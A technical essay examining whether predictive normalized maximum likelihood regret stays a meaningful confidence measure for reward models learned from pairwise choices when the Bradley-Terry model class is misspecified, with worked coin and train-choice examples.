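# Whether normalized maximum likelihood uncertainty remains meaningful under model misspecification in reward learning

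## What normalized maximum likelihood measures, and how rewards are learned from choices

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is a rule for assigning probabilities to data when a forecaster has a fixed set of candidate models and does not know which will fit best. It belongs to the minimum description length principle, a theory of inference that treats learning as data compression. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. The rule also yields a number, the regret, which measures how much worse the forecaster does for not having known in advance which candidate would fit best. Some researchers treat the regret as a measure of confidence, taking a small value to mean that the data determine the forecast about as well as the candidates allow.

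Reward learning infers what a person wants from what the person chooses. A system takes a record of choices, usually between two options at a time, and fits a numerical score, the reward, to each option. Developers of language models rely heavily on reward learning. The standard approach, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), is to learn a reward model from pairwise comparisons and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. A system that acts on an inferred reward needs a measure of how far to trust it, and regret is one possible measure. But the candidate models in reward learning are simplified descriptions of a person, and the real person may match none of them. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the process that generates the data lies outside the set of models under consideration.

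### Log-loss, regret and two tosses of a coin

A learner's hypothesis class is the fixed set of probability models it may use. For a coin, the class might contain one hypothesis for each probability of heads between 0 and 1.

Log-loss, the usual measure of how well a probability forecast did, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so the loss is one bit for an outcome with forecast probability 1/2, three bits for an outcome with probability 1/8, and zero for a correct forecast made with certainty. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The bit comes from coding. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which the message for an outcome has a length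 of minus the log of its probability. Likely outcomes therefore get short messages, and a forecast with lower log-loss encodes what happened in a shorter message.

Regret is a predictor's log-loss minus the log-loss of a reference hypothesis in the class. Researchers use two references. One is the best fit in hindsight, the hypothesis that gives the observed data the highest probability. The other is the best member of the class in expectation, the hypothesis closest to the true process in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log-loss from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true process. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) uses the best member and treats the class as "wrong but useful". When the class omits the true process, even the best member is some distance from it, and more data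 does not reduce this approximation gap. NML uses the best fit in hindsight, so its definition does not involve a true process.

The normalized maximum likelihood of a dataset is its likelihood under the hypothesis that fits it best, divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all possible datasets, each under its own best-fitting hypothesis.

| Tosses | Best-fitting chance of heads | Maximized likelihood | NML probability | Regret of NML | Regret of a fair-coin forecast |
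|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Heads, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Tails, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 bits | 2 bits |

The maximized likelihoods add up to 5/2. Probabilities must add up to 1, so no forecaster can match the best fit in hindsight on every sequence. NML has the same regret on every sequence, the base-2 logarithm of 5/2, or 1.32 bits. The fair-coin forecast has no regret on a mixed pair but two bits on a matching pair, so its worst case is worse than NML's. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that NML has the smallest worst-case regret of any predictor whenever the sum of maximized likelihoods is finite, and his result assumes nothing about where the data come from.

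The logarithm of the sum is also called model complexity, because the sum grows with the number of datasets that some member of the class can fit well. Grünwald and Roos note that for *n* tosses of a coin, this logarithm stays within a constant of half the logarithm of *n*. A class with a single hypothesis has a sum of exactly 1 and a regret of zero, however badly that hypothesis predicts, because the hypothesis is compared only with itself.

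### Predicting one more case

NML assigns a probability to an entire dataset, whereas a reward learner must use past choices to predict which option a person will pick from a new pair. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, adapted NML to this problem as predictive NML (pNML). Other authors call the same rule conditional NML (CNML). It takes an input, such as the description of a new pair, and treats the possible answers as labels.

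1. Add the new case to the training data with the first possible label, and refit the model to the enlarged dataset.
2. Read off the probability that the refitted model gives to that label on the new case.
3. Go back to the original training data and repeat both steps for every other label.
4. Divide each of the resulting numbers by their sum.

The sum in the last step is the normalizer K, and its logarithm is the pNML regret for the new case. This regret is again measured against a best fit in hindsight. Fogel and Feder compare the learner with a "genie" that knows the new case's true label and picks the hypothesis that best fits the training data and the new case together. The genie is not told which case is the test, because no learner could compete with a genie that fit the test case alone.

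For a two-way choice, K lies between 1 and 2. It is at most 2 because it is the sum of two probabilities, neither of which exceeds 1. It is at least 1 because the model refitted with "yes" gives "yes" and "no" probabilities that add up to 1, and K replaces that probability of "no" with the one from the model refitted with "no", which is at least as high. The regret therefore runs from 0 to 1 bit. It is 0 when the new case's label makes no difference to the fitted probability, and 1 bit when the model class can fit either label perfectly, in which case pNML gives each label a probability of one half.

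*Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on sedans in one class and large buses in the other, which must then classify a limousine. A rule based on length puts the limousine with the buses, and a rule based on height puts it with the sedans. Both rules fit the training data, so an ordinary classifier may pick one arbitrarily and give its prediction high confidence. pNML refits the classifier with each label in turn, and because both labels can be fit well, its prediction is uncertain. This requires one complete refit per label for every new case, which takes too much computation for neural networks and has led to approximate versions.

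The coin shows what K responds to. Suppose *k* of *n* tosses have come up heads. Adding another head and refitting gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+1). Adding a tail instead gives tails a probability of (n−k+1)/(n+1). The sum is

K = (n+2)/(n+1),

and division by K gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). Ollivier (2015), in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry*, points out that this is Laplace's old "add-one" rule for estimating the chance of a success. (Applied from scratch to two tosses in a row, pNML gives two heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, where NML gives 2/5, so the rules are relatives and not the same thing.)

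K does not depend on the number of heads. After ten tosses the regret is the logarithm of 12/11, or 0.087 nats, and after a hundred it is 0.0099 nats. Five heads in ten tosses and ten heads in ten tosses produce the same regret, although pNML gives the next toss a 1/2 chance of heads in the first case and 11/12 in the second. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, because epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than the randomness of the toss. If a coin has split its tosses evenly for years, the next toss is still unpredictable, but there is little left to learn about the coin. Ollivier shows a similar result for exponential families, a large group of standard models that includes the normal distribution. For these, K is approximately 1 + d/n, where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of observations.

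Fogel and Feder write that when the regret is small "the resulting learner is reliable", and that the measure may let a learner detect when it lacks knowledge. A later thesis on pNML, *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024), makes the same suggestion and extends the method to linear regression and neural networks. Fogel and Feder's original evidence was modest. They simulated a class of threshold rules, in which the chance of a positive label changes at some barrier between 0 and 1, and plotted the average regret for new cases along that interval. Regret was high near the barrier, where one more label could shift the fitted threshold, and the uncertain zone narrowed as the number of examples grew. But they generated the labels from a member of the hypothesis class, so the simulation does not test misspecification. They also only conjectured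 that a small regret implies good performance on new data for the model that best fits the training set, which is the link that matters most to a user.

An old objection to Laplace's rule suggests why one might hesitate to trust pNML's regret under misspecification. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts the complaint that the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance. pNML makes the same predictions if the hypothesis class contains only constant yearly chances of survival. That class is misspecified, because human mortality changes with age, and pNML wrongly gives the child a higher risk of dying within the year than the old man. The regret is 0.087 nats for the child and 0.012 nats for the old man, and his is lower only because his record is longer.

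### Rewards from comparisons

Most reward learning from comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a reward and sets the probability that a person prefers option A to option B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give A an even chance of being chosen, and a one-unit advantage raises that probability to 0.73. Only the difference between rewards matters and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. In a language model, the reward usually comes from a small added layer that converts the model's internal state into a single number, and training adjusts the reward to maximize the likelihood of the recorded preferences.

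In its simplest form this is logistic regression, the most common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the options are train journeys, each with a price and a duration, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. The inputs for a comparison are the differences in price and duration, and the unknowns are the two weights. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes the model this way even when the options have no features, by giving each option its own reward and coding each comparison as a vector with +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Each hypothesis in the class combines a reward function with a choice model, which is the assumed rule for how choices depend on rewards.

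To score a new comparison, pNML fits the logistic regression twice, once as if the person had chosen A and once as if they had chosen B. Mourtada and Gaïffas compute their closely related predictor the same way, by "solving two logistic regressions", and recommend it because it takes less computation than Bayesian methods, which have to sample from a distribution over weights.

The score depends on which comparisons are already in the data. If a traveller has judged the same two journeys ten times, the Bradley-Terry model has one free quantity, the difference in reward, and behaves exactly like the coin. The regret is 0.087 nats, whether the verdicts were unanimous or evenly split. If all the traveller's past comparisons were between journeys of equal duration, the data don't constrain the weight on time. The model can then fit either verdict on a new pair with equal prices and different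 durations without worsening the fit to the past data, so K equals 2 and the regret is one bit (0.693 nats), which seems appropriate.

Between these extremes the score depends on how well past comparisons cover the new one. Extending Ollivier's expansion to logistic regression gives, for a reasonably large record,

K ≈ 1 + p(1−p) · xᵀH⁻¹x.

Here *x* is the vector of feature differences for the new pair, and *p* is the fitted probability of choosing A. The matrix H is the sum of the corresponding terms p(1−p)xxᵀ over the past comparisons. Directions in which the person has made many informative choices have large entries in H, so they contribute much less to K than directions the person has rarely faced. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* reports the same pattern for linear regression, where the regret is smallest for inputs along the main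 directions of variation in the training data.

The class also lets the learner be nearly certain of the choice probability for a pair that nobody has compared. Suppose a person chooses A over B in 73 of 100 trials and B over C in 73 of 100, but never compares A with C. Under Bradley-Terry the differences in reward add up, and the fitted chance of choosing A over C is 0.88. Refitting with one added choice of A over C gives A a probability of 0.881, and refitting with one added choice of C over A gives C a probability of 0.130. These sum to a K of 1.011, so the regret is about 0.011 nats, roughly what ninety direct trials of A against C would have given.

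When the past choices and the new pair can be separated without error whichever label the new pair gets, unrestricted logistic regression can fit both labels perfectly, and K goes to 2. In a two-dimensional example, Zhou found that this made the predictions close to fifty-fifty over most of the input space, which he considered arguably too conservative. He therefore penalized large weights during the refits, and stronger penalties made the predictions less conservative. With a penalty, however, the score measures something slightly different and depends on the choice of penalty.

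*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used pNML to learn rewards from examples of success, rather than from the comparisons that Bradley-Terry uses. It trained a classifier to tell successful states of a robot's task from the states the robot currently visits, and used the pNML probability of success as the reward. An ordinary classifier can assign almost no chance of success to everything short of the goal, which leaves the robot without guidance. pNML moves the probability for unfamiliar states towards one half, which rewards the robot for exploring them. The method solved navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier methods solved with difficulty or not at all. But the user showed the goal directly, so the method didn't need a model of human choice, and it used the pNML probability rather than the regret.

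### Two ways for the class to be wrong

*Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) describes the problem using two sets: the hypothesis class and the processes that might generate the data. If the two sets are the same, the class is well specified. If the second set also includes processes outside the class, the true process may be one of them, and the learner can at best hope to do about as well as the best hypothesis in the class. In reward learning, a hypothesis has two parts, and either can be wrong.

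The reward class may not contain the true reward. For example, the traveller may care about the number of changes on a journey, while the class includes only price and duration. No pair of weights then expresses what the traveller wants. In the fitted reward, price and duration will stand in for changes to the extent that they correlate with them, and the fit will fail where they do not.

The choice model may also be wrong, even when the class contains the true reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what Bradley-Terry assumes: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward, and choices are independent across pairs and unaffected by who judges. It adds that these assumptions "are often violated in practice". A traveller who tends to click on the first journey listed violates the third assumption.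 So does a person who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the person with the two hundred recorded choices had been like this, pNML would still have reported 0.011 nats for A against C, because the record would have been the same.

However, an error in one part does not always push the true process out of the class. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model by assuming that the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. If a person's choices are noisier, with a scale of two, the Bradley-Terry model with all rewards halved still gives the correct probability of each choice. The class therefore contains the process that generates the data, so by the definition above there is no misspecification, even though the winning hypothesis's rewards are half the true ones. Log-loss does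 not reveal this error because it measures only how well a hypothesis predicts choices.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* surveys work finding that, when the model's assumptions hold, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters of a Bradley-Terry model from enough data. A value of K close to 1 then indicates that the learner's estimates are close to those parameters. A real person's choices may not fit the model, but a K close to 1 still means precisely that one more answer would barely change the prediction fitted within the model class. To use K as a confidence score, people also need to know whether a value close to 1 means that little is left to learn about what the person wants.

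## The case that regret needs no true model

Rissanen, who founded the minimum description length principle, did not think that statistics has to assume a true distribution behind the data. He treated a probability model as a way of describing data, and he compared models by the length of the descriptions they allow. A description length depends only on the dataset and the code, however the data were produced. Suppose a class of reward functions, fixed in advance, allows a code that stores a thousand two-way choices in 700 bits, where a plain list would take 1,000. The class then captures some regularity in those choices, even if nobody chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

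Regret is the difference between two description lengths, so on this view it needs no true model either. Grünwald and Roos note that Rissanen advocated NML in Shtarkov's original form as the purest version of the minimum description length principle. NML suits his outlook because every dataset has a best fit in hindsight.

A well-defined number can still be useless. The stronger part of the case is a set of theorems about how well a forecaster will do when its hypothesis class is wrong.

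### Equal regret on every dataset

Shtarkov's theorem has a short proof. Let M(y) be the maximized likelihood of a dataset y, and let S be the sum of these over all datasets. NML gives y the probability M(y)/S, so its regret on y is

log M(y) − log(M(y)/S) = log S,

which does not depend on y. Now take any forecaster that differs from NML. Its probabilities add up to 1, and so do NML's, so it must give at least one dataset a lower probability than NML does. On that dataset its regret is above log S. NML therefore has the smallest worst case, and no other forecaster ties with it.

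The proof doesn't assume that the observations are independent, that their source stays the same over time, or that they have a probability distribution. On any dataset, the best fit in hindsight has a log-loss no higher than that of the best member of the class, so NML's log-loss exceeds that member's by at most log S. The bound therefore also holds on average under any true process.

For 1,000 tosses and the class of all coins, S is about 40.3 and its logarithm is 5.3 bits. NML's description will therefore be at most 5.3 bits longer than the one based on the best single coin, or about 0.005 bits per toss. This holds even if the tosses come from a coin that wears down, from two coins in alternation, or from someone who picks each result to make the forecaster do as badly as possible.

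Vituri and Feder reach the same theorem by starting with a learner whose model class may be wrong and letting the true process be any distribution. Some of these distributions put all their weight on a single sequence, so the worst-case regret over distributions is at least as large as the worst-case regret over sequences, and NML is again the solution. Prediction with no assumptions about the data is therefore the extreme case of misspecification.

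The theorem requires S to be finite. According to Grünwald and Roos, the sum (or integral) diverges for almost every standard model with unbounded outcomes, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean, so users of NML then have to weight the hypotheses. For two-way choices, S is always finite because *n* choices can produce only 2ⁿ datasets.

### From the genie to the best member

The same proof works for pNML with the training data and the new input held fixed. The genie's probabilities for the possible labels replace M(y), and K replaces S. pNML's regret is log K whichever label occurs, and any other forecast has higher regret on at least one label.

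But the genie is a weaker benchmark than it seems, because the hypothesis that best fits all *n* + 1 cases together may do badly on the new one. Suppose a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, and the next toss is a tail. The genie refits and gives the tail a probability of 2/11, while pNML gives it 1/6, so the regret is only 0.087 nats. The best member of the class is the fair coin, which gave the tail a probability of 1/2, and pNML's log-loss exceeds the fair coin's by 1.10 nats. A small log K therefore puts no useful limit on how much worse pNML can do than the best member on a single case.

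It does limit the average excess if the training cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck.

1. pNML's log-loss on the new case is the genie's log-loss on that case plus log K. This is an identity and holds for every label.
2. The genie's hypothesis depends on which *n* + 1 cases are in the pool and not on their order. Under exchangeability, any of them could equally well have been the new one. The genie's expected loss on the new case therefore equals its expected average loss over the whole pool.
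3. The genie's hypothesis minimizes the total loss over the pool, so its average loss there is no higher than that of any fixed hypothesis, including the best member.
4. The best member's expected average loss over the pool is its expected loss on one new case.

Together these give

E[log-loss of pNML] − E[log-loss of the best member] ≤ E[log K].

None of the steps requires the class to contain the true process. Mourtada and Gaïffas derive their sample minmax predictor by minimizing a general bound of this kind. Without a penalty on the weights, the predictor is pNML. Computing K does not require the new case's answer, so a developer can estimate the bound's right-hand side by averaging log K over fresh, unjudged comparisons.

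Exchangeability makes a large difference when forecasts depend on inputs. Suppose a traveller accepts every fare below some limit and refuses every fare above it, and the class contains all such limits. An opponent who chooses the fares one at a time can always pick one in the range that past answers leave open, and supply whichever answer the forecaster thought less likely. Some limit still fits all the answers, so the best fit in hindsight has no loss, while the forecaster loses at least one bit per fare. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) gives this barrier problem as an example that is hopeless in the worst case but easy with independent draws.

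Among *n* + 1 fares in random order, at most two lie next to the limit, one on each side. The new fare is one of these with probability at most 2/(n+1), and the class can fit both answers only if it is. K is 2 when the class fits both answers and 1 otherwise, so the expected regret is at most 2/(n+1) bits, or 0.02 bits after 99 fares.

An old complaint about Laplace's rule is that it gives an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance of surviving another year, which is too high. The forecast fails because the years of a life are not exchangeable, since the year of death always comes last. If someone shuffled the years of the man's life and drew one at random, a forecast close to 81/82 would be about right.

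### Predicting from outside the class

For logistic regression, the earlier expansion of K shows how large the bound is. H is the sum of p(1−p)xxᵀ over the *n* past comparisons, so the sum of K − 1 over those comparisons is about the trace of H⁻¹H, which is *d*, the number of weights. The average log K for a new comparison from the same source is therefore about d/n. The recorded choices affect this calculation only through the fitted weights, so the average stays near d/n whether or not people choose as the model assumes.

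Guarantees for whole sequences, such as Shtarkov's, do not give this rate directly. The standard way to convert them into a guarantee for a single new case is to average the forecasters from every stage of the sequence, including early ones that had little data. According to Mourtada and Gaïffas, this adds a factor of log *n*, which the direct argument removes. For linear regression with normal noise, they show that the predictor's expected excess loss is at most twice the best that any predictor could achieve if the linear model were true, however far from linear the real relationship is.

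Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, has no such protection. Its expected excess log-loss over the best member is about d_eff/2n for large *n*, where

d_eff = tr(H⁻¹G).

Here H is the average curvature of the log-loss per comparison, and G is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, both evaluated at the best member of the class. If the class contains the true process, the two matrices are equal, d_eff equals d, and the excess of d/2n is the best possible. Otherwise, Mourtada and Gaïffas note, d_eff can be arbitrarily large.

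The trouble comes from comparisons where the best member is too confident. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.99 for some kind of pair, but people choose A only 90% of the time. Such pairs then add about ten times as much to G as they would if the 0.99 were correct. The occasional surprising choices shift the fitted weights a lot, so the weights vary more from one record to the next than the model predicts.

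pNML corrects for this by moving the fitted probability *p* towards one half, by about (K−1)(1−2p). The move is larger for comparisons that the record covers poorly, so in general no single set of weights reproduces all of pNML's forecasts. Statisticians call a predictor improper when its forecasts can fall outside the hypothesis class, as pNML's do.

The third step of the exchangeability argument is also loose, because the genie fits the pool better than the best member does, by about d_eff/2n per case. With this correction, pNML's expected excess for large *n* is about (d − d_eff/2)/n. This equals the optimal d/2n when the class is right. When the class is wrong and d_eff is more than twice *d*, the excess is negative, so pNML predicts better on average than every hypothesis in its class.

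These figures describe large samples. Mourtada and Gaïffas also prove a bound for any sample size, using a version with a penalty on large weights. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than R and that the learner wants to compete with every weight vector no longer than B. The expected excess is then

O((d + B²R²)/n).

The *d* comes from log K, as before. The B²R² comes from the penalty. The genie now minimizes loss plus penalty, so the third step adds the penalty on the best member's weights to that member's loss.

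Predictors that must stay inside the class cannot match this in general. Mourtada and Gaïffas cite an earlier result that no such predictor can guarantee a better rate than

min(BR/√n, d·e^(BR)/n).

For example, with five weights, 10,000 comparisons and BR = 10 (which allows log-odds of up to 10), the improper bound is about 0.01 and the in-class limit is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A hundred times more data reduces the improper bound by a factor of 100 but the in-class limit by only a factor of 10. The in-class limit starts to fall in proportion to 1/n only at about 120 million comparisons.

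Bayesian mixtures, which average the forecasts of many weight vectors, are improper too. Foster and colleagues used them in 2018 to get fast rates for logistic regression and left open whether a method requiring less computation could do the same. Mourtada and Gaïffas describe their two refits as a partial answer.

In reward learning, misspecification therefore strengthens one part of the case for pNML. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, maximum likelihood would be hard to improve on with enough data, and pNML would offer little besides its score. The more overconfident the best Bradley-Terry model is, the more pNML gains over it. However, the results assume fixed features, so they cover the last layer of a language model's reward model with the rest of the network frozen, but not training the whole network.

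### What a wrong class adds to the regret

An upper bound for one predictor leaves open how much harder the problem becomes when the class is wrong. Feder and Polyanskiy studied this for whole sequences, and Vituri and Feder (2024), in *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting*, for the next case after a batch of training data. Both treat the problem as a game. A forecaster picks a distribution Q, and an opponent picks the true process P from a set that is larger than the hypothesis class. The forecaster's regret, this time against the best member in expectation, is

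D(P‖Q) − D(P‖best member),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The subtracted term is the approximation gap. The opponent wants a process that the forecaster will predict badly, but any distance between that process and the class counts against the opponent, because the best member suffers from it as well.

The game can be solved by letting the opponent choose at random among processes. The regret is linear in the opponent's odds and convex in Q, so by the minimax theorem it makes no difference who moves first. If the opponent's odds are known, the forecaster's best reply is to average the processes with those odds as weights. The average divergence from that mixture is the mutual information between the process and the data, meaning the amount that the data reveal on average about which process produced them. The minimax regret is therefore

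max over the opponent's odds of [mutual information − expected approximation gap].

For a batch, the mutual information is what the next case reveals beyond what the training data have already revealed.

This formula shows why a wrong class adds so little. Take the class of coins with a chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, and suppose the opponent considers a coin with a chance of 0.81. That coin is only 0.01 nats per toss from the class, but over 1,000 tosses the gap adds up to 10 nats. On average, 1,000 tosses can reveal at most about 3.2 nats about an unknown coin. The opponent would lose far more than it could gain, so it stays with coins inside the class or just outside it.

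Both papers turn this into a general bound. If the larger set of processes is not too rich, the misspecified regret lies between the well-specified regret of the class and that of a slightly enlarged class, up to a vanishing term. Vituri and Feder (2026) computed the regret for the next toss numerically. The table gives it as a multiple of 1/2n nats, where *n* is the number of tosses.

| Hypothesis class (chance of heads) | True coin may lie in | Regret × 2n, n = 100 | Regret × 2n, n = 1,000 |
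|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.8710 | 0.9798 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 0.8728 | 0.9816 |
| Slightly wider than 0.25 to 0.75 | The same range | 0.9171 | 0.9837 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.9908 | 1.0027 |

With 1,000 tosses, the regret is 0.9798/(2n) when the class is right and 0.9816/(2n) when the true coin can be any coin, a difference of less than a millionth of a nat. The best forecaster barely changes either. For a class of coins with heads probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, it in effect adds about 1.3 heads and 1.3 tails to the observed counts, whether or not the true coin must lie in that range. When the class contains every coin, it adds about 1 of each, as pNML does.

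Feder and Polyanskiy studied normal distributions with a known spread and an unknown d-dimensional mean in a bounded region. They proved that for any true process that generates independent draws, the total regret is the same as in the well-specified case, up to a term that vanishes as *n* grows. Regret against the best fit in hindsight is d/2 nats larger. They attribute the difference to the hindsight fit's ability to adapt to the particular data that came up. This adds the same d/2 nats even when the class is right.

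Feder and Polyanskiy show that NML does not achieve this optimal value. In their counterexample, an outcome is almost always zero but occasionally enormous, so one outlier can move the sample average outside the range of means in the class. NML falls short of the optimum in this example by about an eighth of a nat in total, however long the sequence. They fixed the problem by mixing NML with a heavier-tailed distribution. The shortfall is tiny, and a two-way choice cannot produce the enormous values used in the counterexample. Still, NML is the best possible forecaster only against the worst sequence, and a forecaster who knows that the draws are independent can sometimes do slightly better.

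The general bound is not always tight. Vituri and Feder restate an example by Feder and Polyanskiy in which each observation is an infinite list of numbers. Number *j* in the list is an unknown mean between 0 and 2⁻ʲ plus standard normal noise. In the model class, only the first mean varies and the rest are zero. The well-specified regret of this class grows like log *n*, but the regret of any enlarged class, however slightly enlarged, grows like log² *n*. This is because the enlargement allows infinitely many tiny nonzero means, and the number detectable from the data grows with *n*.

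The theorem gives log² *n* only as an upper bound on the misspecified regret, so it does not establish Vituri and Feder's conclusion that this regret must grow like log² *n* and exceed the well-specified regret by an unlimited factor. In the example, a simple forecaster achieves regret that grows like log *n* by predicting plain noise for every number after the first. Every hypothesis in the class makes the same prediction for those numbers, so the losses cancel and only the regret on the first number remains. The example shows that the upper bound can be far too high, but not that misspecification can make the regret itself large.

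### Mixtures of the class, and forecasts that depend on inputs

The optimal forecaster in these results mixes all the processes that might be true. For a coin this is easy, but nobody can list all the ways in which a person might choose. Vituri and Feder therefore also studied forecasters that may mix only the hypotheses in the class, as an ordinary Bayesian learner does. For exponential families and long sequences, the smallest worst-case regret of such a forecaster is

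well-specified regret + ½ · max over true processes of (d − d_eff),

where d_eff is the same trace, tr(H⁻¹G), that determines the excess of maximum likelihood. The correction is largest when the data vary less than the class expects. Since d_eff cannot be negative, the correction is at most d/2 nats for the entire sequence. For coins between 0.25 and 0.75 with an unrestricted true coin, Vituri and Feder found a constant extra cost of about 0.3 bits.

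They also give an example with dependent data. Suppose heads and tails alternate almost perfectly, and the class contains only independent tosses. The best member is the fair coin. The number of heads hardly varies from one sequence to the next, so d_eff is close to zero and the mixture incurs nearly the full half nat. If the coin almost always repeats its last result, the best member is still the fair coin, but the sequences are nearly all heads or nearly all tails. The mixture adapts to whichever kind occurs and predicts far better than the fair coin, so its regret is strongly negative.

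For a single new case after a large batch, misspecification matters even less. The leading term of the regret is still d/2n, and only terms of order 1/n² change. The best mixture weights are also the same as in the well-specified case, so choosing them does not require knowing how the class is wrong.

Most of these results concern forecasts without inputs, such as forecasts of coin flips, but a reward learner forecasts a choice given a pair of options. Vituri and Feder describe their batch results for forecasts with inputs as preliminary. They obtain the same formula, mutual information minus the expected gap, but assume that the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. This is true for a researcher who draws pairs at random from a fixed catalogue, but not for a company that collects comparisons of answers to its users' questions. For sequences with inputs, they have an exact formula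 only when each choice depends on past and present inputs alone and the inputs are independent draws from a known distribution. They have a lower bound for a wider set of processes, and they call the problem largely unresolved even when the model class is correct.

The exchangeability argument is therefore the better foundation for reward learning. It requires only that the new pair arises in the same way as the old ones, and nobody has to know what that way is. Under this condition, pNML is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, or better, on average over comparisons like those in the record. An agent that searches for options with a high reward breaks the condition.

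Suppose the person with circular preferences chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.73, and the record contains 300 comparisons spread at random over the three pairs. The best Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same reward and treats every choice as a coin flip, with a log-loss of 0.693 nats. With two free differences in reward, the average log K is about 2/300, so pNML's expected log-loss is at most about 0.70 nats. A forecaster who knew the preferences were circular would have a log-loss of 0.583 nats, but the guarantee doesn't bound pNML's loss relative to that forecaster's. If the record contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, the guarantee does not apply to a new choice between A and C, because that choice is unlike the earlier ones. After a hundred comparisons of each of those two pairs, pNML gives A a probability of 0.87, but the person chooses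 A 27% of the time. The expected log-loss is about 1.5 nats, more than twice that of a coin flip, while the regret is still 0.011 nats.

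## The case that regret cannot see what every hypothesis gets wrong

A forecaster who knew that the person's preferences were circular would predict much better than pNML, but pNML's regret doesn't reflect this. The same problem arises whenever the hypothesis class is wrong, because regret compares a learner with the hypotheses in its class, and an error that all of them share cancels out.

### The term that regret leaves out

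Vituri and Feder define the regret against the best member as D(P‖Q) minus the approximation gap, where P is the true process and Q is the predictor. Moving the gap to the other side gives

D(P‖Q) = regret against the best member + D(P‖best member).

The left side is Q's expected excess log-loss over the truth, which is what a user would most like to know. For exchangeable cases, the average of log K bounds the regret but not the gap, because pNML computes K from hypotheses inside the class, and the gap is the distance from the class to the truth, which lies outside it.

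The two terms can differ greatly, and the regret can even be negative. In the earlier example, where a coin almost always repeats its last result, the best member is the fair coin, which needs 1,000 bits to describe 1,000 tosses. The true process needs about one bit, to record whether the run is heads or tails, so the gap is about 999 bits. A standard mixture of all coins needs about 5.8 bits, so its regret is about −994 bits and its excess over the truth is only 4.8 bits. After working through this case, Vituri and Feder note that "regret can only be interpreted as the compression redundancy of the universal learner" relative to the best member. Redundancy here means extra code length, which may be low because the learner predicts well or because the best member predicts badly.

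In this example, the learner is not limited by its hypothesis class. The more worrying case for reward learning is a learner that ends up very close to the best hypothesis in its class when that hypothesis is far from the truth.

### A class that leaves out the day of the week

Suppose a traveller chooses between a fast, expensive train (A) and a slow, cheap one (B). The traveller picks A with probability 0.9 on workdays and 0.1 at weekends. The record contains as many workdays as weekend days, but each hypothesis in the class assigns A the same probability on both.

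The best member gives A a probability of 1/2. If the traveller picked A in 50 of 100 recorded choices, pNML also predicts 1/2, and its regret is log(102/101), or 0.0099 nats. This forecast has an expected log-loss of 0.693 nats, compared with 0.325 nats for a forecaster who knew the traveller's habits. The gap is 0.368 nats, about 37 times the pNML regret. After 10,000 choices with the same even split, the pNML regret falls to 0.0001 nats, but the gap is unchanged.

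Now suppose a developer gives the class a separate probability for each kind of day, and the recorded choices match the traveller's true frequencies exactly.

| Recorded choices | Hypothesis class | Forecast of A on a workday | Reported regret (nats) | Excess log-loss over the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One probability for all days | 0.500 | 0.0099 | 0.368 |
| 100 | One for workdays, one for weekends | 0.885 | 0.0194 | 0.001 |
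| 10,000 | One probability for all days | 0.500 | 0.0001 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | One for workdays, one for weekends | 0.900 | 0.0002 | Below 0.0001 |

The better class has twice the reported regret because each of its probabilities is estimated from half the data. A developer who chose the class with the lower regret would choose the worse one.

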